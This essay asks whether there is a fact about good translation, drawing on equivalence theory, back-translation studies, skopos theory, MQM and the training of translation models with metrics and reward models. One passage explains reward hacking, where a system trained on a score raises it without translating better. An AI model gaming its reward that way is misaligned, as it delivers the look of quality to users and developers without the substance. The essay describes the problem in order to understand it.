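# Is there a fact about good translation, and what does the answer imply for specifying values?

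## What it means to ask whether a translation is good

To translate "I am glad that you agree" into French, a translator must choose between two words for "you". "Tu" addresses one person whom the speaker knows well, while "vous" addresses one person at a polite distance, or several people. The translator can write "Je suis content que tu sois d'accord" or "Je suis content que vous soyez d'accord", and either version conveys something about the relationship between speaker and listener that the English does not specify. The translator must also choose between "content" for a male speaker and "contente" for a female one. The example comes from *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), whose system wrote "vous" when given only the sentence and "tu" when also instructed to write as one friend to another.

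Such gaps turn up between any two languages. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that languages differ in what their speakers must convey and hardly at all in what they may convey. To translate his example "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the speaker completed the hiring and whether the worker was a man or a woman, since Russian verbs and nouns mark both. An English speaker might find a question about the worker's sex "irrelevant or indiscreet", but a Russian speaker has to answer it. Jakobson notes that a translator can state both options. In a language with separate forms for two and for more than two, "She has brothers" becomes "She has either two or more than two brothers". The French spelling "content(e)" also gives both options, though few people write to a friend like that. A translator might also recast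 the sentence. "Je me réjouis que nous soyons d'accord" ("I am delighted that we agree") avoids both the pronoun and the gender, but the verb is rather formal, so the translator still has to judge social distance.

Context helps, as Jakobson also noted. If the translator learns that the speaker and the listener are women, friends, chatting on a phone, and that the remark is sarcastic, that settles "tu" and "contente" but leaves other choices open. A subtitler might well prefer "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" (roughly "Oh great, so you agree after all"), which brings out the sarcasm. A translator preparing the same message as evidence for a court would probably keep to "Je suis contente que tu sois d'accord", because lawyers may argue over every added word. The facts about the two friends are the same in both jobs, but the French will be used differently. Translators use the word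 "brief" for a statement of the intended use, the audience and the conditions of the job.

### Three answers

Is there a fact about which French sentence is good? People who work on translation have given three kinds of answer.

On the absolute view, there is a fact about whether a translation is good, whatever its purpose. *Defining Translation Quality* (Koby, Fields and colleagues, 2014) sets out a "narrow" definition that comes close to this view. The message must be "transferred completely into the target text, including denotation, connotation, nuance, and style", and the result should in most cases read as if a native speaker had written it. Clients may still need to specify many things, such as the type of text, but many requirements apply to every job even if nobody mentions them. The article recalls a long debate at the NATO translation office in Brussels, where a veteran translator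 rejected the idea that quality depends on audience and specifications, arguing that a professional can hold only one view of quality, which does not change with the job.

According to the purpose-relative answer, there is a fact about whether a translation is good only once someone has fixed its purpose and audience. Under the "broad" definition in the same article, a good translation has the accuracy and fluency its audience and purpose require, and meets whatever other terms the client and translator have agreed. Supporters of this definition point to jobs where polishing the text does harm. An intelligence analyst who translates intercepted messages may have orders to leave spelling and grammar alone unless a mistake could affect a commander's decision, because the information loses value with delay. Defenders of the narrow definition reply that clients often do not know what they need.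 A client who agrees to a rough translation may complain when it arrives, and some translators hold that they owe a minimum standard even to a client who has waived it. The five authors say they never settled the matter, but they agree that people expect some accuracy and some fluency from every translation. A French sentence that means "I am sorry that you agree" is a bad translation under either definition, for almost any brief.

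On the no-fact answer, judgments of quality express preference or convention, whatever the brief says. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, a relativist about some subject takes "A is P" as short for "A is P in relation to C", where C might be a culture or a set of beliefs. Here C is the judge's own taste or the habits of the judge's community, and nothing about the job determines which taste or habits are correct. The purpose-relative answer has the same form, with the brief as C, but a client can write the brief down and everyone can then judge by it. This is more like choosing a temperature scale, which philosophers do not usually count as relativism in the disputed sense.

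The no-fact answer leads to what philosophers call faultless disagreement. In an example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob finds aubergines tasty, Margaret does not, and neither seems to be wrong. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, reports that most theorists now reject the idea as incoherent. The usual complaint is that people who disagree find fault with each other's view, so if "good" only means "good by my standard", two revisers who quarrel over "tu" don't actually disagree. One possible reply is that they do disagree, because they are arguing about which version to print and only one can be printed. Their disagreement is then about what to do rather than about a fact.

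Each answer implies a different prediction about when good judges will disagree. If the absolute answer is right, competent judges who have the source text, its setting and enough time should converge with or without a brief, and where they don't, at least one of them is wrong. If the purpose-relative answer is right, good judges should split over "vous" and "tu" until someone tells them who will read the French, and then agree, apart from plain mistakes and matters the brief doesn't cover. If the no-fact answer is right, some disagreement should remain even after a full brief, probably along lines of taste, training or culture, without anyone having made a mistake.

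Counting how many judges agree will not settle which of these views is right. People often disagree about hard factual questions, so disagreement alone does not show that there is no fact, and translators from the same school may agree because they learned the same convention. We learn more from how far disagreement shrinks once judges know the translation's purpose. There may also be no single answer for all of translation. One could be an absolutist about a missing "not", hold the purpose-relative view about "tu", and think that only taste separates "super" from "génial".

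### How developers train and score a translation system

Most current translation systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further on translation. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes this process for a family of models that anyone can download.

The team first trained a general model on source texts and their translations to make it more likely to produce such translations. People had written some of these, but for many languages another model wrote 128 candidate translations of each source text, and the team kept those that scored best on a quality metric, a program that rates translations.

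There are two main kinds of translation metric. The older kind compares the system's output with a reference translation, usually written by a person, which is treated as the right answer. ChrF, for instance, counts the short runs of characters that the two share. If the reference has "vous soyez", a candidate with "tu sois" loses points, although both are correct French for the same English. "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" loses many more. The newer kind is a model trained on human ratings to predict a score. MetricX, for example, gives a score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst) and can do so without a reference.

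Google's team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes translations, a program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The team added together rewards from MetricX, a model that marks errors as an expert would; ChrF, a general-purpose scorer; and a naturalness judge that deducts points for wording no native speaker would use. A client who wants the foreignness of the original to show would not want that last reward. Finally, professional translators marked errors in a sample of the output using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that weights the errors and adds them up.

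The team recommends a prompt with blanks for the two languages and the text. The prompt includes a request for cultural sensitivity but no blank for who will read the translation or why.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that metrics and reward models both take in a text and score how good it is. Gehrmann sees breadth as the key difference, since metrics tend to specialise while reward models tend to judge many tasks. People also use the scores differently. They use metrics to find out where a system falls short, and rewards to change the system directly. Training on a score is riskier than only monitoring it, because the system can find ways to raise the score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, early systems trained on word overlap sometimes produced text that scored well but was not fluent.

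For many tasks there is no reference to compare with, and developers use preference tuning. People, or other models, look at two outputs and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, gives the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a judge prefers A is

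P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of one half. If three out of four choices favour the "vous" sentence over the "tu" sentence, the formula puts "vous" ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The gap is the same whether every judge leans slightly towards "vous", or three quarters of the judges have a business letter in mind and always want "vous" while the rest are thinking of a friend and always want "tu". If the data do not record which reader each judge had in mind, the reward model cannot distinguish these situations, and it scores a difference between audiences as a difference in quality. A system trained hard to maximise that score will tend to write "vous" to everybody.

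### Why developers count translation among the measurable tasks

Some rewards need no model of human preference. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. Developers call these verifiable rewards. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the group that coined the term first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a checking program can also accept many different correct solutions. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction, calling a task verifiable when correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

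Researchers often put translation on the verifiable side of that line. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained models on Swiss legal texts with ChrF as the reward. They call the single reference translation the "ground truth" and the reward "verifiable". In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) also use "verifiable" for earlier systems whose reward came from COMET, a learned metric, and even for one whose reward came from another language model acting as judge. It is hard to see how that judge differs from a reward model.

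There are decent reasons for the habit. Many existing translations can serve as references (the Swiss collection has about 631,000 sentence pairs for training), and a metric can score thousands of outputs in the time a human reviser takes to read one page. Parts of translation are also checkable. *Tower+* (2025) describes training on instructions such as changing dates from day-month-year to month-day-year during translation, and a few lines of code could check whether a system had done so. Law is a more favourable case than a chat between friends, which has neither strict terminology nor a brief. An and colleagues chose a metric that is sensitive to exact wording because legal terminology is strict, and their prompt asked for "Swiss legal parlance", which amounts to a one-line brief.

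Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what good solutions are, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score comes in degrees. Any automatic metric is fast, can run many checks at once, and gives scores in degrees, whatever it measures. The other two properties, agreement and a close link between score and quality, depend on the task, and both are disputed for translation.

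*Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough test of whether a task description is complete. Two experts read the description, and each writes a program to check answers. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one program also passes the other. If the task is "Translate 'I am glad that you agree' into French", one expert may accept only "vous" while the other accepts both "vous" and "tu", so a translation with "tu" passes only one program. If the task also says "for a close friend", the experts will agree on the pronoun, but they may still disagree about whether to accept "finalement".

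A mistake here would matter beyond translation because developers use the same methods for much vaguer goals. Lambert writes that preferences became central to training as researchers looked for a way to optimize for complicated objectives like "human values". A reward model then has to combine honesty, harmlessness, tone and taste into one number, along with the culture and psychology of the people who made the comparisons. Translation should be easier to score because it has a source text to check against and a profession that has long argued about standards. If a translation score can include a choice like "vous" as accuracy, a score for kindness or fairness can include similar choices, with less to check them against. Researchers are also still working out how far training on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, which is the subject of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026).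 They will misread their results if they have sorted the tasks wrongly.

The remedy depends on which of the three answers is right. If there is a fact about which translation is good regardless of purpose, developers need better judges and more of them. If the fact depends on purpose, more ratings of the same kind will only measure more precisely how a mixture of audiences judges the output, and developers have to find out what each user wants it for. If there is no fact, someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. A developer who wrongly assumes there is a fact regardless of purpose leaves that decision to whoever happened to write the reference translations or make the comparisons.

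## The view that a good translation is equivalent to its source

Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg a day and not to drink alcohol. A translation that drops the "not", turns 5 mg into 50 mg or adds advice the manufacturer never gave is bad for the patient, the pharmacist who has to explain it and the court that later hears the case. Anyone who reads both languages can find these faults by comparing the two texts, without knowing what the translation is for. This is the best evidence for the absolute answer. Its supporters usually appeal to equivalence, the idea that a good translation has the same meaning, effect or function as the source text (the text being translated).

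Some translation services have built their quality control on such comparisons. Williams, in *Translation Quality Assessment*, describes a system that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau used to check the 300 million words it delivered each year. Evaluators took 400-word samples and counted major and minor errors. A mistranslation was major if it contradicted an essential part of the message or strayed far from the message's meaning. A single major error kept a text out of the top two grades, but a text with twelve minor errors and no major ones was still "fully acceptable".

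The evaluators had to decide for themselves which elements were essential, and they found it hard to agree. Williams reports that some evaluators treat a wrong number as very serious, particularly in financial, scientific or technical texts, while others expect the reader to notice and correct it. Both groups accept that the number is wrong but disagree about how much it matters. After years of complaints from translators, the Bureau gave up its official grades but continued to count errors.

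### Nida's two kinds of equivalence

Defenders of equivalence accept that the words of two languages do not match one for one. Munday (2016), in *Equivalence and Equivalent Effect*, reprints a verse from the Gospel of John that the American linguist Eugene Nida translated from Greek in stages. The word-for-word version is "became man, sent from God, name to-him John". Even the next, minimal stage requires different grammar: "There was a man, sent from God, whose name was John".

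Nida worked on Bible translation, where readers may live two thousand years after the first audience and on another continent. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. A translator aiming at formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the source. They translate nouns as nouns, translate a key term the same way every time, and keep idioms more or less literal, adding footnotes where readers would be lost. A translator aiming at dynamic equivalence tries to give the new readers much the same relation to the message as the first readers had.

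In Romans 16:16 Paul tells the Christians in Rome to "greet one another with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and may add a note that this was a customary greeting. Nida's example of a dynamic translation is from J. B. Phillips's English New Testament, which has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Similarly, "white as snow" can become "white as egret feathers" for people who have never seen snow and who use the egret phrase for anything very white.

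Nida therefore judges a dynamic translation by how readers respond. He also requires a good translation to make sense, convey the spirit and manner of the original, and read naturally, but he treats natural style partly as a means to a similar response. Someone who knows both languages and cultures well should be able to say of the translation, "That is just the way we would say it."

This test is hard to apply to an ancient letter, because nobody can ask the Romans how they felt about the kiss. Nida concedes that translators are not always sure how the original audience responded, or was supposed to respond. The handshake also loses the word "holy", and perhaps some of the warmth. The translation theorist Lawrence Venuti used this example in a lecture to attack the principle of equivalent effect. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), a translator's blog post on Nida's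 death, agrees that the example has aged badly but calls Venuti's argument a fallacy, since one poor example does not refute the principle. That seems right, because Nida himself says a dynamic translation must still reflect the meaning and intent of the source, so one can reject the handshake on his terms.

A response test can at least show what living readers understood. *Lessons learned from the translation of the Internalised Stigma of Mental Illness* describes how Xhosa speakers in South Africa read a translated psychiatric questionnaire. One item was "I can't contribute anything to society because I have a mental illness". All the participants took "society" to mean their own community, and thought the item was about giving back money or physical labour. None understood the idiom behind "out of place in the world", although two connected it with feeling unappreciated or not belonging.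 A researcher who compared only the wording might have missed both problems.

But readers can understand an item without responding to it as the original readers did. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, doubts that anyone can measure an "equivalent response". Researchers had tried methods such as reading-aloud tasks and ratings, but House judged that none captured anything as complex as translation quality. The methods also largely ignored the source, even though readers may respond very well to a text that says something quite different from the original.

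### House's model, step by step

Juliane House, a linguist at the University of Hamburg, compares the texts instead. The evaluator first describes the source under four headings. Field is the text's subject matter and the activity it belongs to. Tenor covers the writer's attitude and the social distance, relative power and formality of the people involved. Mode is the channel, including whether the text is written to be read or spoken, and how far it draws the reader in. Genre is the class of texts that share its purpose, such as business letters or sermons. The evaluator then uses this profile to work out the text's function, which is its use in its particular situation.

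For example, a woman texts her friend a sarcastic "I am glad that you agree." The field is an everyday disagreement that has just ended. The tenor is teasing, between two people who are close and equal. The mode is writing that imitates speech, to which the writer expects a reply, and the genre is the chat message. The message's function is to accept the friend's agreement while complaining that it took so long.

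The evaluator then profiles the translation in the same way and lists the differences. "Je me réjouis que nous soyons d'accord" ("I am delighted that we agree") has roughly the right content but is too formal for a chat, so it is listed as a mismatch of tenor. Wrong meanings, omissions, additions and broken grammar go on a separate list of outright errors. "Je suis désolée que tu sois d'accord" ("I am sorry that you agree") belongs there, even though its tenor is about right. The evaluator reports where and how the translation departs from its source, but doesn't give a total score.

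Not every departure is a fault, because House distinguishes two types of translation. An overt translation is openly a translation. Readers of a famous author's letters know that the author was writing to somebody else, and the translator lets them "eavesdrop". A covert translation works in the new language as if someone had written it there. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg recommend this standard for survey questionnaires in *Questionnaires in Translation* (1998), because a respondent should simply be able to answer the questions. The two types have to match the source at different levels:

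| Level | Overt translation | Covert translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and grammar | Yes | No |
| Field, tenor and mode | Yes | No |
| Genre | Yes | Yes |
| Function | Only by giving access to the original's function | Yes |

In a covert translation, the translator may apply what House calls a cultural filter, which adapts the text to the new readers' habits of communication. House wants such changes to be based on research, such as studies that found different preferences about directness and explicitness in German and English. Without evidence of a difference, the translator should assume the two cultures are compatible. If a translator alters the text at random in the name of culture, House calls the result a "version" rather than a translation. A children's edition of a novel is also a version, because it adds a purpose the original did not have.

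The model applies well to Romans 16:16, where keeping the kiss with a footnote suits an overt translation and replacing it with a handshake is an attempt at a covert one. But the evaluator has to know which type to expect before deciding whether the missing kiss is a fault, and the Greek text does not determine the type. House accepts that the choice also depends on the reasons for the translation, the intended readers and publishers' policies. An evaluator who knows these already has most of a brief. The equivalence view therefore takes purpose into account at an early stage, although only to choose between two types of translation.

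House separates linguistic description from social evaluation. Description can show that a translation has moved from intimate to formal, but judging whether that is bad also draws on social, ethical and personal considerations. House insists that a judgment without the description is useless, but also that description alone cannot establish whether a translation is "good" or "bad". This is a large concession from a leading defender of equivalence. Williams replies, in effect, that assessment must go further, because without criteria of goodness evaluators only describe strong points and defects. Anyone who rates accuracy, style and format separately still needs a way to combine the ratings into one verdict.

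### Back-translation as a check

If a good translation has the same meaning as its source, translating it back should recover the original. Researchers who run international surveys often rely on this idea to check questionnaires in languages they cannot read. A second translator, who has not seen the English original, translates the questionnaire back into English, and a reviewer compares the two English texts. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) cites a review in which 38 of 47 nursing studies with translated questionnaires had used this method. The psychologist Richard Brislin, its best-known advocate, supported it with Nida's idea of a similar response.

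Back-translation does turn up errors. Behr and Hanke (2019) give an example in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*. A question about charities mentioned "campaigning", which was translated into German as "Wahlkampf", an election campaign. The back-translation exposed the error because it read "election campaigning".

In another of their examples, a faulty German translation passed back-translation. The English item was "I have felt downhearted and depressed", and the back-translation was "I've felt low and depressed". But the German had "depressiv", which suggests the illness more than a low mood. English uses "depressed" for both, so the back-translation didn't show the difference. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg point out that a capable back-translator can also hide a fault by repairing it, since good translators routinely improve awkward texts.

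Back-translation can also raise false alarms. A question about the activities of "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". A reviewer who reads only English would suspect a mistake, but Behr and Hanke list this as a false alarm. Few languages distinguish between clubs and societies the way English does.

False alarms seem to be common. Tyupa studied 37 medical questionnaires, with 1,321 items, that had been translated into Ukrainian. The reviewers queried 43% of the items and changed 10%, so more than three quarters of the queries led to no change. Some of those queries may have identified real problems that the translator persuaded the reviewer to drop. When two translators rendered the Ukrainian word for "restless" back into English as "anxiety" and "concerned", the reviewer asked for a closer synonym, but the Ukrainian translator insisted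 that the word was right. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr had additional people repeat the comparison for a European survey, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers who read the translation itself found many problems that the comparison had missed.

Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg compare back-translation to a primitive metal detector, which picks up some things, misses many and cannot identify what it has found. They add that it is less objective than it looks, because someone who knows both languages still has to decide which differences matter. Back-translation also favours literal translations. "Holy kiss" would survive translation into another language and back, while a reviewer comparing the result with Paul's text would reject "hearty handshake" at once, whatever its effect on readers. Comparing two English texts is easy and needs no bilingual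 judge, but it measures how well the wording can be recovered.

Behr and Braun (2023), in *How does back translation fare against team translation?*, compared back-translation with review by a team that discusses the translation in the target language. They started from English–German translations with 29 known problems. The team's review removed all of them, while back-translation left 22. They then tested some of the rival wordings in a web survey. Answers differed significantly for five of fifteen items, and only one of those differences could be clearly traced to an error that back-translation had left in. Most of the faults they had found in the text made no measurable difference to the survey's results. They still prefer the team's version, partly because people who make the effort to answer a survey deserve clear questions. That is a reasonable view about what researchers owe respondents,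 but the survey data neither support nor undermine it.

### Equivalence of what?

An example from cApStAn, a company that works on test translation, illustrates the main objection. A school test asks how many sides a hexagon has. In some languages the correct word for "hexagon" means "six-sided figure", so a faithful translation keeps the meaning but makes the question useless, because it gives away the answer. A translator who replaces the hexagon with another shape keeps the question useful but changes its meaning.

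Nida describes a similar conflict within a single word. In emotional tone the English "home" is close to the French "foyer", which also means a hearth. But to refer to the place where somebody lives, a French speaker usually says "maison", "habitation" or "chez" with a pronoun. A translator who can't have both must rank tone against reference. (The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and doubted that there is always a fact about sameness of meaning in the first place.)

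Nida does rank meaning above style where there is no happy compromise between them. But he immediately adds that nobody should apply this ranking mechanically, for reasons that depend on the text and on what people want from it. He says Bible translators usually turn Hebrew poetry into dignified prose because people generally regard biblical content as much more important than biblical form. Somebody who loves the Psalms as poems might put form first, and it is hard to see what further fact about the Hebrew would show that person to be mistaken. Nida, the most famous theorist of equivalence, did not hold the absolute view himself. He concludes that evaluators can weigh the many relevant factors differently, so there will always be "a variety of valid answers" to whether a translation is good.

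Other scholars wanted to drop the concept. Mary Snell-Hornby counted 58 types of equivalence in German writing on translation and argued that the term creates an illusion of symmetry between languages. Pym (1995), in *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange*, replies that a word with 58 senses can hardly create one particular illusion, and that the linguists she attacked had never assumed symmetry. Nida's dynamic equivalence presupposes that languages differ a good deal. These points answer the charge of naivety but do not solve the ranking problem.

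House defends equivalence by arguing that it was always relative to a context, and that we need it to tell translations from other texts. House interviewed thirty German support staff and students, who thought of a translation as a reproduction of another text, with comparable value. On this account a summary or a children's edition may be excellent, but we should judge it as something other than a translation. The argument separates translations from other texts, but it helps less in choosing between two French sentences that both count as translations, and ranking function above wording in a covert translation is still a choice.

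Pym gives up more, treating equivalence as a belief that makes translation work as a social practice. Translators produce equivalence for "people who pay to believe" that the new text equals the old one in whatever respect is relevant. A patient who reads a translated leaflet trusts that its dose is the manufacturer's dose, and can fairly complain if it isn't. This explains why a sentence the translator invented is a breach of trust, and why it matters whether a text is presented as a translation or as a free adaptation. But Pym leaves open which respect is relevant, so his equivalence alone is not enough to grade translations.

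Some facts about departures from the source remain fairly solid. Competent readers can establish that a "not" is missing, that a dose has changed or that a friend has become a stranger. They hardly need to ask whether the first two are bad, but the purpose-relative answer can explain that too, because almost every use of a medical leaflet depends on the right dose. To separate the two explanations, we need a case where matching the source could fail the reader. Suppose the original leaflet contains a misprint, 50 mg where the manufacturer meant 5 mg. A translator preparing it as evidence for a court case should write 50 mg, since the misprint may be what the case is about, but a translator preparing it for patients should query the figure, because printing an equivalent text would do harm.

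## The view that a good translation serves its purpose

A translator who copies a misprinted dose when translating for a court, but queries it when translating for a patient, is already judging a translation by its purpose. The German scholar Hans Vermeer developed this view into a theory in the late 1970s and called it skopos theory, after the Greek word for aim. *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (Reiß and Vermeer, 2014) sets out the theory in full. The book first appeared in German in 1984, when most translation scholars in Germany still based their work on equivalence.

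Vermeer starts from action in general. People act because they prefer some future state of affairs to the present one. Translating is an action too, so the first thing to ask about a translation is what the new text is for. Vermeer writes this "skopos rule" as a formula:

Trl = f(Sk)

Reiß and Vermeer hold that a translation is a function of its purpose, or skopos, which depends in turn on the recipient. They give the example of the first chapter of Genesis. Someone translating it as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words, even if some of the meaning is lost. Someone translating it as literature should aim for what the new readers find beautiful, and someone translating it for information should convey the meaning. Reiß and Vermeer conclude that there is no such thing as "the" translation of a text.

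The next requirement after purpose is coherence, which means that the translation must make sense to its new readers, given their knowledge and situation. Christiane Nord (2018), in *A functional typology of translations*, describes a tourist text about Munich that opens with a German proverb, literally "Love passes through the stomach". The Spanish and Portuguese versions translate the proverb word for word and call it a well-known saying, which is odd for readers who have never heard it. The French version avoids this problem by calling it a German proverb.

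Fidelity to the source text ranks last of the three rules. Schäffner explains in *Skopos theory* that it requires only that some relationship to the source remain once the translator has satisfied the other two. But fidelity can itself be the purpose, as it is for the court, so the rule does not always permit free translation. Reiß and Vermeer also describe translation as irreversible, so they would not expect a back-translation to recover the original.

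### One leaflet, three briefs

Translators need to know a translation's purpose before they start, so Nord introduced the translation brief. Liu, Lo and colleagues write in *Evaluation Briefs* that a brief typically covers the purpose, the readers, and the time, place and medium of reading. A 2015 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists 22 elements, including the style guide and the variety of the language. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) treats only purpose, audience and style as essential for every job.

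Suppose three readers need a French translation of a British medicine leaflet. The first is a patient in France who will take the tablets. The second is an official at the French regulator who wants to compare what British patients read with the medical data. The third is a judge hearing the case of someone the tablets harmed.

| In the English leaflet | For the patient | For the regulator | For the court |
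|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 50 mg", a misprint for 5 mg | Ask the manufacturer, then print 5 mg | Keep 50 mg and flag it | Keep 50 mg |
| "low blood pressure" | "tension basse", the everyday phrase | "hypotension", the term in the data | "tension basse", because the injured person read everyday words |
| "In an emergency call 999" | "appelez le 15", the French number | Keep 999 and explain it | Keep 999 |
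| "Do not drink alcohol or drive for the first 24 hours" | Find out whether the alcohol ban also ends after 24 hours, and say so | Keep the ambiguity and flag it | Keep the ambiguity, which the lawyers may argue about |

Nord would call the patient's version instrumental, because it works as a leaflet in its own right. The court's version is documentary, because the judge reads it to learn about a leaflet that other people used. The distinction resembles House's between covert and overt translation, but House ties the choice mainly to the kind of source text. Nord ties it to the purpose, so one source text can need both kinds, as this leaflet does.

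In all three columns, no version may drop the "not", invent a side effect or name a different drug. The absolute and the purpose-relative answers can both explain this, so a harder test is a brief that calls for dropping the "not". A teacher might order such a text to test student revisers. It would serve that purpose well, but many translators would still call it a bad translation. Critics of skopos theory have made the same point more generally. Schäffner cites Werner Koller, who held that in "translation proper" the source text remains the standard whatever the purpose, and Andrew Chesterman, who noted that a translation can fulfil its skopos perfectly and still be poor in its choice of words or style. A skopos theorist can agree that the teacher's text is a bad translation only by saying that the word "translation" already implies some purposes, such as telling readers what the source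 says.

In practice, many translators never see a brief. Nord (2018), in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium*, reports the advice that clients who will not explain what they need must "take what they get", which is often a text that suits many uses but doesn't meet all of the reader's needs. Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger, who studied medical translators, found this attitude understandable when time and money are short, but warned that it could lead to problematic leaflets for patients, who would get a worse text because the client withheld information.

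### How the view entered practice

The translation industry has largely adopted the purpose-relative answer, at least officially. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the error-marking scheme that Google's professional translators used to check TranslateGemma, began with a definition of quality. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013) define quality as requiring "required accuracy and fluency for the audience and purpose", a perspective they call "Skopos-oriented". Koby and colleagues, Lommel among them, later debated a similar "broad" definition.

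Lommel and colleagues conclude that no single metric can work for every translation job, because it would hold a novel and a weather bulletin to the same standard. MQM is therefore a catalogue of issue types, with 108 in its 2013 version. An evaluator first describes the job along twelve dimensions, including audience, purpose and register, and then picks the relevant issues, usually no more than a dozen. Missing content is normally an error in a full translation, but a subtitler has to cut, so an evaluator of subtitles should ignore most omissions. Style might not count in a manual for service technicians but count heavily in an advertisement. The severity of an error also depends on how the translation will be used, since a "critical" issue is one that makes part of the text unfit for its purpose.

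The catalogue also covers a fault that you can't find by comparing a translation with its source. An American manual says, correctly, that the ground wire is bare copper. A German translation that repeats this is accurate, but in Germany the wire has green and yellow insulation. MQM lists the problem under "verity", partly so that clients stop blaming translators for it.

Lommel and colleagues still accept that people can conceive of accuracy and fluency in absolute terms, and that in many settings everyone expects both in full unless told otherwise. The purpose then determines how much accuracy a job requires, but not what accuracy is. For Vermeer, the purpose also determines which kind of resemblance to the source matters.

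ISO's standards have moved in the same direction. Its standard for translation services, ISO 17100, mostly regulates how a company works. *MQM-DQF*, a 2018 tutorial, argued that such a process standard could not show whether the product was any good.

It added that 95% of the text from one large provider went out unchecked. ISO 5060, from ISO (2024), covers the translation itself and gives guidance on scoring it with error types and penalty points. According to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, evaluators compare the translation with its source and classify errors "with respect to translation evaluation specifications". Evaluators therefore need specifications before they can classify errors this way.

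Machine translation researchers adopted MQM's error types more readily than its definition of quality. Kayano and Sugawara observe that these researchers often leave the specifications implicit. For some years, the field's main annual competition asked judges to rank translations from best to worst. Liu and colleagues point out that it gave no specific guidance on what makes one translation better than another.

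Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, ask the field to change this. They cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. A professional asks for a brief, but most users have never heard of one and paste in a text without saying whether they want to get the gist of it, publish it or hold a conversation. Carpuat and colleagues want researchers to judge translations by how well they suit a particular use, and they endorse Liu and colleagues' proposal to give human judges an "evaluation brief". They also want systems to accept something like a translator's brief as input. Existing systems can adjust formality, terminology or reading level, but usually only one at a time, and experiments with fuller briefs are recent.

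Their case study is hospitals, where clinicians often rely on general-purpose translation apps. In one experiment, tools that estimate translation quality generally helped physicians decide when to rely on a translation, but failed to detect the most clinically severe errors, which the physicians most needed to know about.

### A treaty that served its purpose

Reiß and Vermeer write that in translation "the end justifies the means". Pym complained that such a theory produces "mercenary experts" who will fight for any purpose that pays. *The End of an Era?*, a Pneuma Review article on skopos theory and the Bible, gives the example of a translator who could replace "Sorbonne" with "Oxford" on a job applicant's CV because British employers know Oxford better. Skopos theory can fault this translation because an employer who checks will think the applicant lied, and the CV will have failed, but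 it is harder for the theory to fault a deception that works.

The Treaty of Waitangi may be one. In February 1840 William Hobson, a naval officer whom the British government had sent to acquire New Zealand, needed Māori chiefs to sign a treaty. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated the English draft overnight. In the English text the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text they cede "kāwanatanga", which means something like governorship and comes from "kāwana", the Māori version of "governor". The next article of the Māori text promises them "tino rangatiratanga", or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures, while the English text promises them undisturbed possession of their property. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, nearly all of them the Māori text.

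Williams knew stronger words for sovereign power, because he had used "kīngitanga" (kingship) and "mana" (authority) five years earlier when translating a declaration of Māori independence. Historians disagree about why he did not use them again. In *The Treaty of Waitangi* (1987), Claudia Orange argued that he probably chose ambiguous wording to secure agreement, believing that Māori would be better off under British rule. Williams's defenders reply that a chief could not sign away his mana, so the word would have been a poor choice. Ned Fletcher, in *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022), argues that the British took "sovereignty" to mean a power to govern that was compatible with Māori running their own affairs. If so, the two texts mean much the same thing and Williams translated well. Williams later wrote that he had avoided English expressions with no good Māori equivalent,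 while preserving the spirit of the treaty.

The objection to skopos theory is strongest if Orange is right. In that case, the translation helped Hobson get the signatures he wanted, but the chiefs did not learn what the British thought the chiefs were giving up. If Fletcher is right, later governments are to blame for claiming more than either text had given them, and the translation is not a counterexample. In either case, many signatories did not agree to what Britain later claimed. The Waitangi Tribunal, a New Zealand commission of inquiry, concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

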